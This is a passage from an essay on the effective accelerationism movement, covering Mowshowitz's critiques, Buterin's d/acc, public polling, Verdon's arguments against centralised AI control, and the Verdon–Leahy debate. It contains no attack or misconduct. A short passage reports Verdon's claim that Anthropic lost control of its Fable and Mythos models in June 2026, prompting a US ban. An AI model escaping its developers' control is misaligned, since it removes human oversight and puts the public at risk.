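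One reader objected that society had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else, so there must be more than one dial for technological progress. Another doubted that anybody could keep such a bargain, since a mass movement against AI might form whether or not the negotiators wanted it. Nobody could make the bargain on behalf of e/acc either, especially if it was only a meme.

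By December Mowshowitz thought the reply had been a further declaration of "ad hominem internet war". He still hoped for a deal, and he saw a promising basis for one in a November essay by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin called his proposal d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralisation, democracy or differential. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he was responding to Andreessen and to e/acc. Buterin argued that technology is usually very good for people but that AI might be an exception, and he didn't want governments to take control of AI to protect everyone. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and pandemic protection.

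Buterin did what Mowshowitz asks of e/acc's more reasonable supporters: he stated a position and gave reasons for it. Turing Church counts d/acc as one of e/acc's forks, though it has its own name. On LessWrong, however, one reader wondered how people could unite behind a ten-thousand-word manifesto, and challenged others to sum it up in a paragraph without looking. Another noted that it has little to offer people who think some technologies have to be slowed down. That was the disagreement the trade needed to settle. In April 2026, Buterin and Verdon were still arguing about whether anyone can or should steer AI, on a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

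### The forecasts

The writer Alexey Guzey expected the uproar to pass and to hasten the end of e/acc, which he thought would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz guessed that within a year "we will have moved on to a different label."

Guzey was wrong. According to the article Low reposted, followers were as enthusiastic as ever in the week after the unmasking. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned "effective accelerationism" when commenting on Donald Trump's presidential election win in November 2024, and Verdon was still giving interviews about it in July 2026. Mowshowitz did a little better, because the name no longer seems necessary to the argument. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), the description of the Buterin debate introduces Verdon only as the founder and chief executive of Extropic. But no new label has replaced e/acc, and d/acc is a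 rival to it.

Some of the movement's supporters gained political influence as the name became less important. After the 2024 election, technology executives and investors looked forward to less regulation and easier mergers. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, as his party's platform had promised. That August, Andreessen Horowitz helped to start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than 100 million dollars to spend supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry. People could support all of this without believing in the will of the universe, and businesses have always lobbied against regulation. The industry also didn't get everything it wanted. 404 Media wrote in a headline that tech companies that backed Trump for acceleration had got a "decel president", using an insult that had spread well beyond the people who coined it.

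Public opinion looks much as Mowshowitz predicted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. On Twitter in 2023, that 64% would have counted as decels. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, published by Our World in Data in November 2026, compared five surveys and found the same pattern in all of them.

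These surveys do not show that e/acc caused the unease. They included no questions about the movement, and people have reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to Beff Jezos. Asparouhova thinks technologists adopted the label in response to a public that was already worried, which suggests that the unease contributed to e/acc's popularity.

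## The arguments against slowing AI, and the debate with Connor Leahy

Unpopular views can be correct, and Mowshowitz wanted Verdon to defend his own against someone who disagreed. "I will be right here with this microphone," Mowshowitz wrote in December. He had hoped Verdon would accept an offer from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long, well-prepared interviews. Verdon had once been keen to appear on Patel's show, but now he ruled out a debate in any form and accused Patel of crypto grift. Patel offered to drop the moderator and stream the conversation live, in case Verdon was worried about fairness, but Verdon still declined.

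Mowshowitz called this a pattern, since Verdon had also backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Verdon did debate at least once, in September 2023, when Liron Shapira, who now hosts a show called Doom Debates, argued with Bayeslord and other accelerationists on X for well over three hours. Verdon joined a little over an hour in. Shapira recalled in *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) that it was the only time Verdon hadn't been "too chicken to debate me".

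By the time of Mowshowitz's post, Verdon had promised to debate Connor Leahy. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, put the chance of the debate at 83%.

### Why e/acc distrusts central control

Verdon and Bayeslord had already made a case against slowing AI in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, and much of it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They first argue that regulators have limited knowledge of the economy, a chaotic system in which small changes can have large and distant effects. Officials see only part of it, because information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and they reason about it with simple models in which changing a rule has one or two obvious results. Even a state that watched everybody would have to reduce what it saw to ideas that humans can follow. They also argue that a central authority is fragile, since anyone who corrupts the top of the hierarchy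 controls everything below it.

They conclude that people should let the market find out what a new technology is good for, because many companies try different things and competition selects what works. Heavy regulation makes everyone behave alike, which leaves society with fewer options when circumstances change. In a footnote, they imagine an archipelago of small "network states" with different forms of government, competing for members and capital.

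The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning in the 1940s. It's a good argument against letting a ministry decide how many shoes to make, but a weaker one against banning something. To ban leaded petrol, governments had to know that lead damages children's brains, but they didn't need a model of the whole economy. And if civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of a rule, it is also too chaotic for anyone to predict the effects of a race to build superintelligence. Verdon answers that a free system notices its mistakes and adapts, but it can do that only if it survives them.

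### What Fisher's theorem can prove

The authors support their case for variety with a result from Ronald Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness means how many descendants an organism leaves, and variance measures how much the organisms differ. For a simple population that reproduces in rounds and passes its fitness on unchanged,

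rise in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness

In a made-up example that isn't from the manifesto, a dish holds two equally common types of bacteria. One leaves 1.0 descendants per round and the other leaves 1.2, so average fitness is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one round, the fitter type makes up about 54.5% of the dish, and average fitness has risen by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. If every bacterium had started with a fitness of 1.1, selection would have changed nothing, so Verdon is right that adaptation needs variety.

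But the variety disappears if you keep going. After twenty rounds, the fitter type makes up more than 97% of the dish, and the variance is about a tenth of what it was. Selection uses up the differences it works on and stops unless something supplies new ones. Startups can supply them in a market, but sometimes one company beats all the others and stays on top. Someone who took Fisher seriously might therefore want strong competition law.

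Fitness also has no connection with being good for people. The same mathematics applies when the fitter bacteria are the ones that resist antibiotics. A LessWrong reader made the same point by saying that "cancer" is the word for the entity most inclined towards growth.

The formula also leaves out anything that kills both types at once. Suppose each round carries a 1% chance that somebody spills bleach into the dish. As long as the dish survives, average fitness rises as before, but the chance of surviving a hundred rounds is about 37%.

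Hsu put a version of this objection to Verdon in 2026. He suggested that people worried about AI would welcome as much variance as possible, as long as somebody reduced the risk of a very bad outcome for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions also come from the extremes. He compared the worriers to people who keep their money out of the stock market, so it is safe but doesn't grow. But sensible investors limit their losses, because they can't profit from a recovery after going bankrupt. Society can also often cut off one extreme without losing the other. For example, restricting access to smallpox doesn't stop laboratories from developing new vaccines.

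### Fear and concentrated power

In the same interview, Verdon's first reply to people who fear AI was that their fear helps cause the disaster. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for an idea that makes itself real. He argues that brains predict the future and then steer towards what they predict, as a car goes where the driver is looking. In his examples, people who dread pandemics study dangerous viruses until one leaks, and companies that dread AI hackers train a model to hack.

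He said much the same in a live audio session in 2024, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). He argued that a free market offers little incentive to look for new viruses, since there is hardly any profit in them, whereas safety researchers look for them deliberately.

Some history supports Verdon. Greer reminded him that Altman had once credited Yudkowsky with some of AI's progress, and that people in Berkeley now regret having sped it up. Verdon agreed that they had sped it up. He said they described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of the labs saw it as a potential product and recruited the believers to build it. I think he's right that the warnings attracted people to build AI. But those people sped AI up by building it, which is what Verdon wants everyone to do.

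He also ignores his own advice when the danger is an asteroid. He told Hsu that a civilisation that kept accelerating would have the technology to protect itself, while a stagnant one might decide it needn't think about asteroids and be wiped out. He needs to explain why thinking about disaster would help people survive an asteroid but lead to their deaths from AI.

Verdon's argument about power is better. He believes the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because whoever is far ahead can predict and dominate everyone else. Hsu explained how an attempt to control AI might create such a gap. If one country, say Singapore, refuses to slow down, it wins, so control has to be worldwide. Whoever runs the authority in charge can then control the rest of humanity. Verdon imagines this authority using a "singleton", a single AI with no rivals, to "engineer consent for anything". He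 said he would rather die or move to Mars with Elon Musk than let that happen.

Verdon thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good person, but that concentrated power attracts people who aren't. He wants open-source models, a personal AI for everyone, and a "Second Amendment for AI compute", modelled on the American right to bear arms. He would expect secret cheating on any pause agreed between the United States and China.

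In June 2026 the US government banned what the presenter of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 transcript* (2026) called "the most powerful AI model we've got". Verdon used that month's trouble over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as an example. He said the company had lost control of its own creation because it was too far ahead, and he thought nobody would be having the conversation if OpenAI and xAI had had models as strong.

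Anyone who wants to slow AI down should have an answer to this, and "world government" isn't a reassuring one. But a race can also produce a singleton. Verdon himself says that Anthropic seems close to creating one, and it reached that point in a country that had barely regulated AI. Open source narrows the gap only if the companies with the most computing power give their best models away. People who want to do harm would then get those models too, and Verdon is relying on better AI in everyone else's hands to stop them.

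He has softened his position a little. He told Greer that he used to want no centralisation at all and now wants a balance, with governments setting something like a single interest rate and leaving the rest to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, but he thinks none is best until people work out how the technology really works. Two years earlier, Leahy had tried to find out when that would be.

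### Nearly three hours with Leahy

ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* came out on 3 February 2024. The podcast billed Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer", and its moderator rarely intervened. According to the chapter list, the two men spent fifteen minutes on whether anyone should ban any technology and another eight on leaded petrol, and they reached a chapter called "AI discussion" after an hour.

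One viewer took notes throughout the debate and posted them on LessWrong as *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. This viewer was somewhere between the two camps, thought AI might one day threaten humanity, and hoped to hear a good argument for slowing down. The first note begins "This is insufferable." By then, after the discussion had jumped around a lot, Verdon had conceded that it might be right to ban some technologies. This was an important concession because he had written that the best way to proceed was to let the market find a technology's uses.

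Leahy then asked whether people should hide the discovery of a machine that could collapse the false vacuum. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a large enough disturbance could start a bubble of the lower state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Verdon countered that a civilisation that had stopped growing would be helpless against hostile aliens.

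The viewer wanted them to get to the topic. A reader replied that this *was* the topic, and compared it to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which humanity keeps drawing marbles from an urn. Each marble is a new technology, and a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Another reader answered that nobody has drawn a black marble yet, and that anyone who wants to restrict technology should first prove there is one in the urn. Drawing it would be the only conclusive proof, so that standard is hard to meet.

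The false vacuum came up again when Leahy and Verdon discussed what e/acc wants to maximise. Verdon said free energy, and Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the vacuum. The viewer called this "bad faith", because you can push anybody's stated goal to an absurd extreme. Someone who likes puppies doesn't want farmers to abandon their fields to cuddle puppies. But a reader pointed out that Verdon says his values come from physics, and the formula he relies on contains no reasonable exceptions, so I think Leahy's question was fair. It does have an answer, which another reader hinted at, that nobody could put the released energy to work.

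They also argued about "is" and "ought", the old philosophical point that facts alone don't tell you what to value. Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and answered that evolution had built it into humans. Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought", and he was right. Evolution may well explain why people like their friends, but it doesn't follow that they should care about whatever evolution was selecting for. The viewer thought the accusation was just a fancy way to dismiss Verdon. Leahy could have explained the point in two sentences, and one of his own supporters complained that he hadn't.

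Leahy's question about fighter jets annoyed the viewer even more. Leahy pressed Verdon to say whether people should publish the blueprints of the F-16, said he was only probing Verdon's intuition, and then asked whether people should publish an AI that could design one. He later explained that he asks "if AI were that dangerous, would you agree not to open-source it?" before arguing about whether it is dangerous. More than one opponent has told him no, and then there is no point in discussing the danger, because proving it wouldn't change their minds. This is a sensible way to find out where people disagree, but it works badly on someone who suspects a trap and takes twenty minutes to answer.

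Late in the debate, he made his main argument, that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, with "no plan to ever stop rolling or removing the bad faces", eventually rolls death. He didn't claim to know when or how things would go wrong. He saw AI as the most pressing case, and said he would have worried about nuclear weapons if he had been born fifty years earlier.

In the bacteria example, if the chance of bleach stays at 1% in every round, the bacteria are certain to die eventually. But if it starts at 1% and halves each round, they have about a 98% chance of surviving forever. So Leahy's conclusion depends on whether anyone is making each new technology safer than the last, and he was right to demand a plan.

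Verdon agreed that people should improve policy and institutions, but said it was "far too early" to do so for AI. Leahy asked, "So when is the right time?" Verdon could only say that it wasn't now, and Leahy yelled that Verdon didn't have a plan.

The viewer sided with Verdon and compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, but said it would be a reason to slow down if an AI trained to collect diamonds in Minecraft hacked its computer instead. A reader answered that if NASA found a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years, nobody would wait to act until it was about to arrive. The comparison is a little generous to Leahy, since astronomers can calculate a comet's path. But it shows that waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough to act on, and Verdon never said why he expected that.

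### Mowshowitz's three Jezoses

Mowshowitz published timestamped notes on the debate and divided Jezos into three characters. He liked "Actually Based Beff Jezos", who admits that there are trade-offs and argues about how much of one thing to give up for another. Mowshowitz found this character's view of the world remarkably close to Leahy's and his own, and on many questions closer to his own than mainstream opinion is. The few differences mattered a great deal because they led to different decisions.

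"Bold Based Beff Jezos" was civil too, but kept making much stronger claims as though they were the same as the modest ones. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey, after the castle whose defenders retreat from the open bailey to the fortified motte when attacked. Verdon would say that "all we are saying is" something modest, and Mowshowitz could find him claiming much more within a few minutes. Both debaters accused people of "bait and switch", a similar complaint. Verdon's written case has a similar gap between keeping some variety in society, which few people would object to, and having no rules for AI, which many more would.

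Mowshowitz also credited Verdon with excellent questions, many of which he thought had no good answers. The day after the debate came out, Verdon asked his audience who would keep a central organisation in check if people gave it the power to keep AI safe. That question still lacks a good answer. "They never have an answer for it," Verdon said in the session, which AlphaGrowth transcribed.

The third character, "Caustic Based Beff Jezos", stayed away from the debate and returned to Twitter afterwards. He accused Leahy of grandstanding, invited Yudkowsky to debate him, and then claimed that Leahy had called for violence. Leahy had been talking about the limits societies put on competition, which police and armies ultimately enforce. Even the reader who defended nearly everything else Leahy did was embarrassed by his "headshot comment" and thought it could sound like a veiled threat, so Leahy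 seems to have illustrated his point with a remark about shooting Verdon.

Mowshowitz thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake but had neither threatened anyone nor urged an attack. He noted that Verdon had reacted sensibly at the time, calling it a mistake without seeming worried. He wrote that the accusation was therefore either deliberate nonsense or a sign of paranoia that Verdon hadn't shown in the debate.

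Verdon has since given a simpler explanation. He told Greer that he can "ship like 100 tweets per day", which reach far more people than one careful post. He saw this as a war for space in people's minds, because policy follows opinion, and he thinks his side has won for now. This explains the caustic character, and it also means his followers mostly hear from that character, who doesn't talk about trade-offs.

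### Misgivings on the safety side

Mowshowitz and both participants thought the debate had gone well. The viewer who took notes disagreed and called Leahy's behaviour "seriously embarrassing to the AI safety movement". The debate didn't change this viewer's mind about AI, but it lowered their opinion of people who treat Leahy as an authority. The reader who defended Leahy thought he had been "correct about everything" and that Verdon had wasted time by dodging.

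A third reader agreed with Leahy but thought Verdon had won the debate "even though his arguments sucked", because he was better at controlling the mood. This reader wanted someone like Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and experienced professor, to do the next debate. That might have been a better conversation, though another reader doubted that Verdon was worth Bengio's time.

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's own post worried that the safety side was picking up the tribalism it complained about, and suggested that people correct a bad argument against e/acc whenever they would have corrected the same argument against themselves. By that rule, the claim in Mowshowitz's December post that Verdon puts growth ahead of nearly everything else would need correcting. Verdon accepted in the debate with Leahy that some bans could be right and that growth wasn't the only thing he valued for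 its own sake. He also took part politely, which the December post gave readers little reason to expect.

When the debate finally reached AI policy, the two men argued about whether there would be time to act later. This was a factual disagreement of the kind Yudkowsky had doubted existed.

The debate supported Mowshowitz's complaint that e/acc's supporters mix reasonable and unreasonable positions under a single name, since Verdon himself mixed them for nearly three hours. Mowshowitz had praised Verdon in December for owning his beliefs, but by February he wished that Verdon would "fully own or disown each of his positions".
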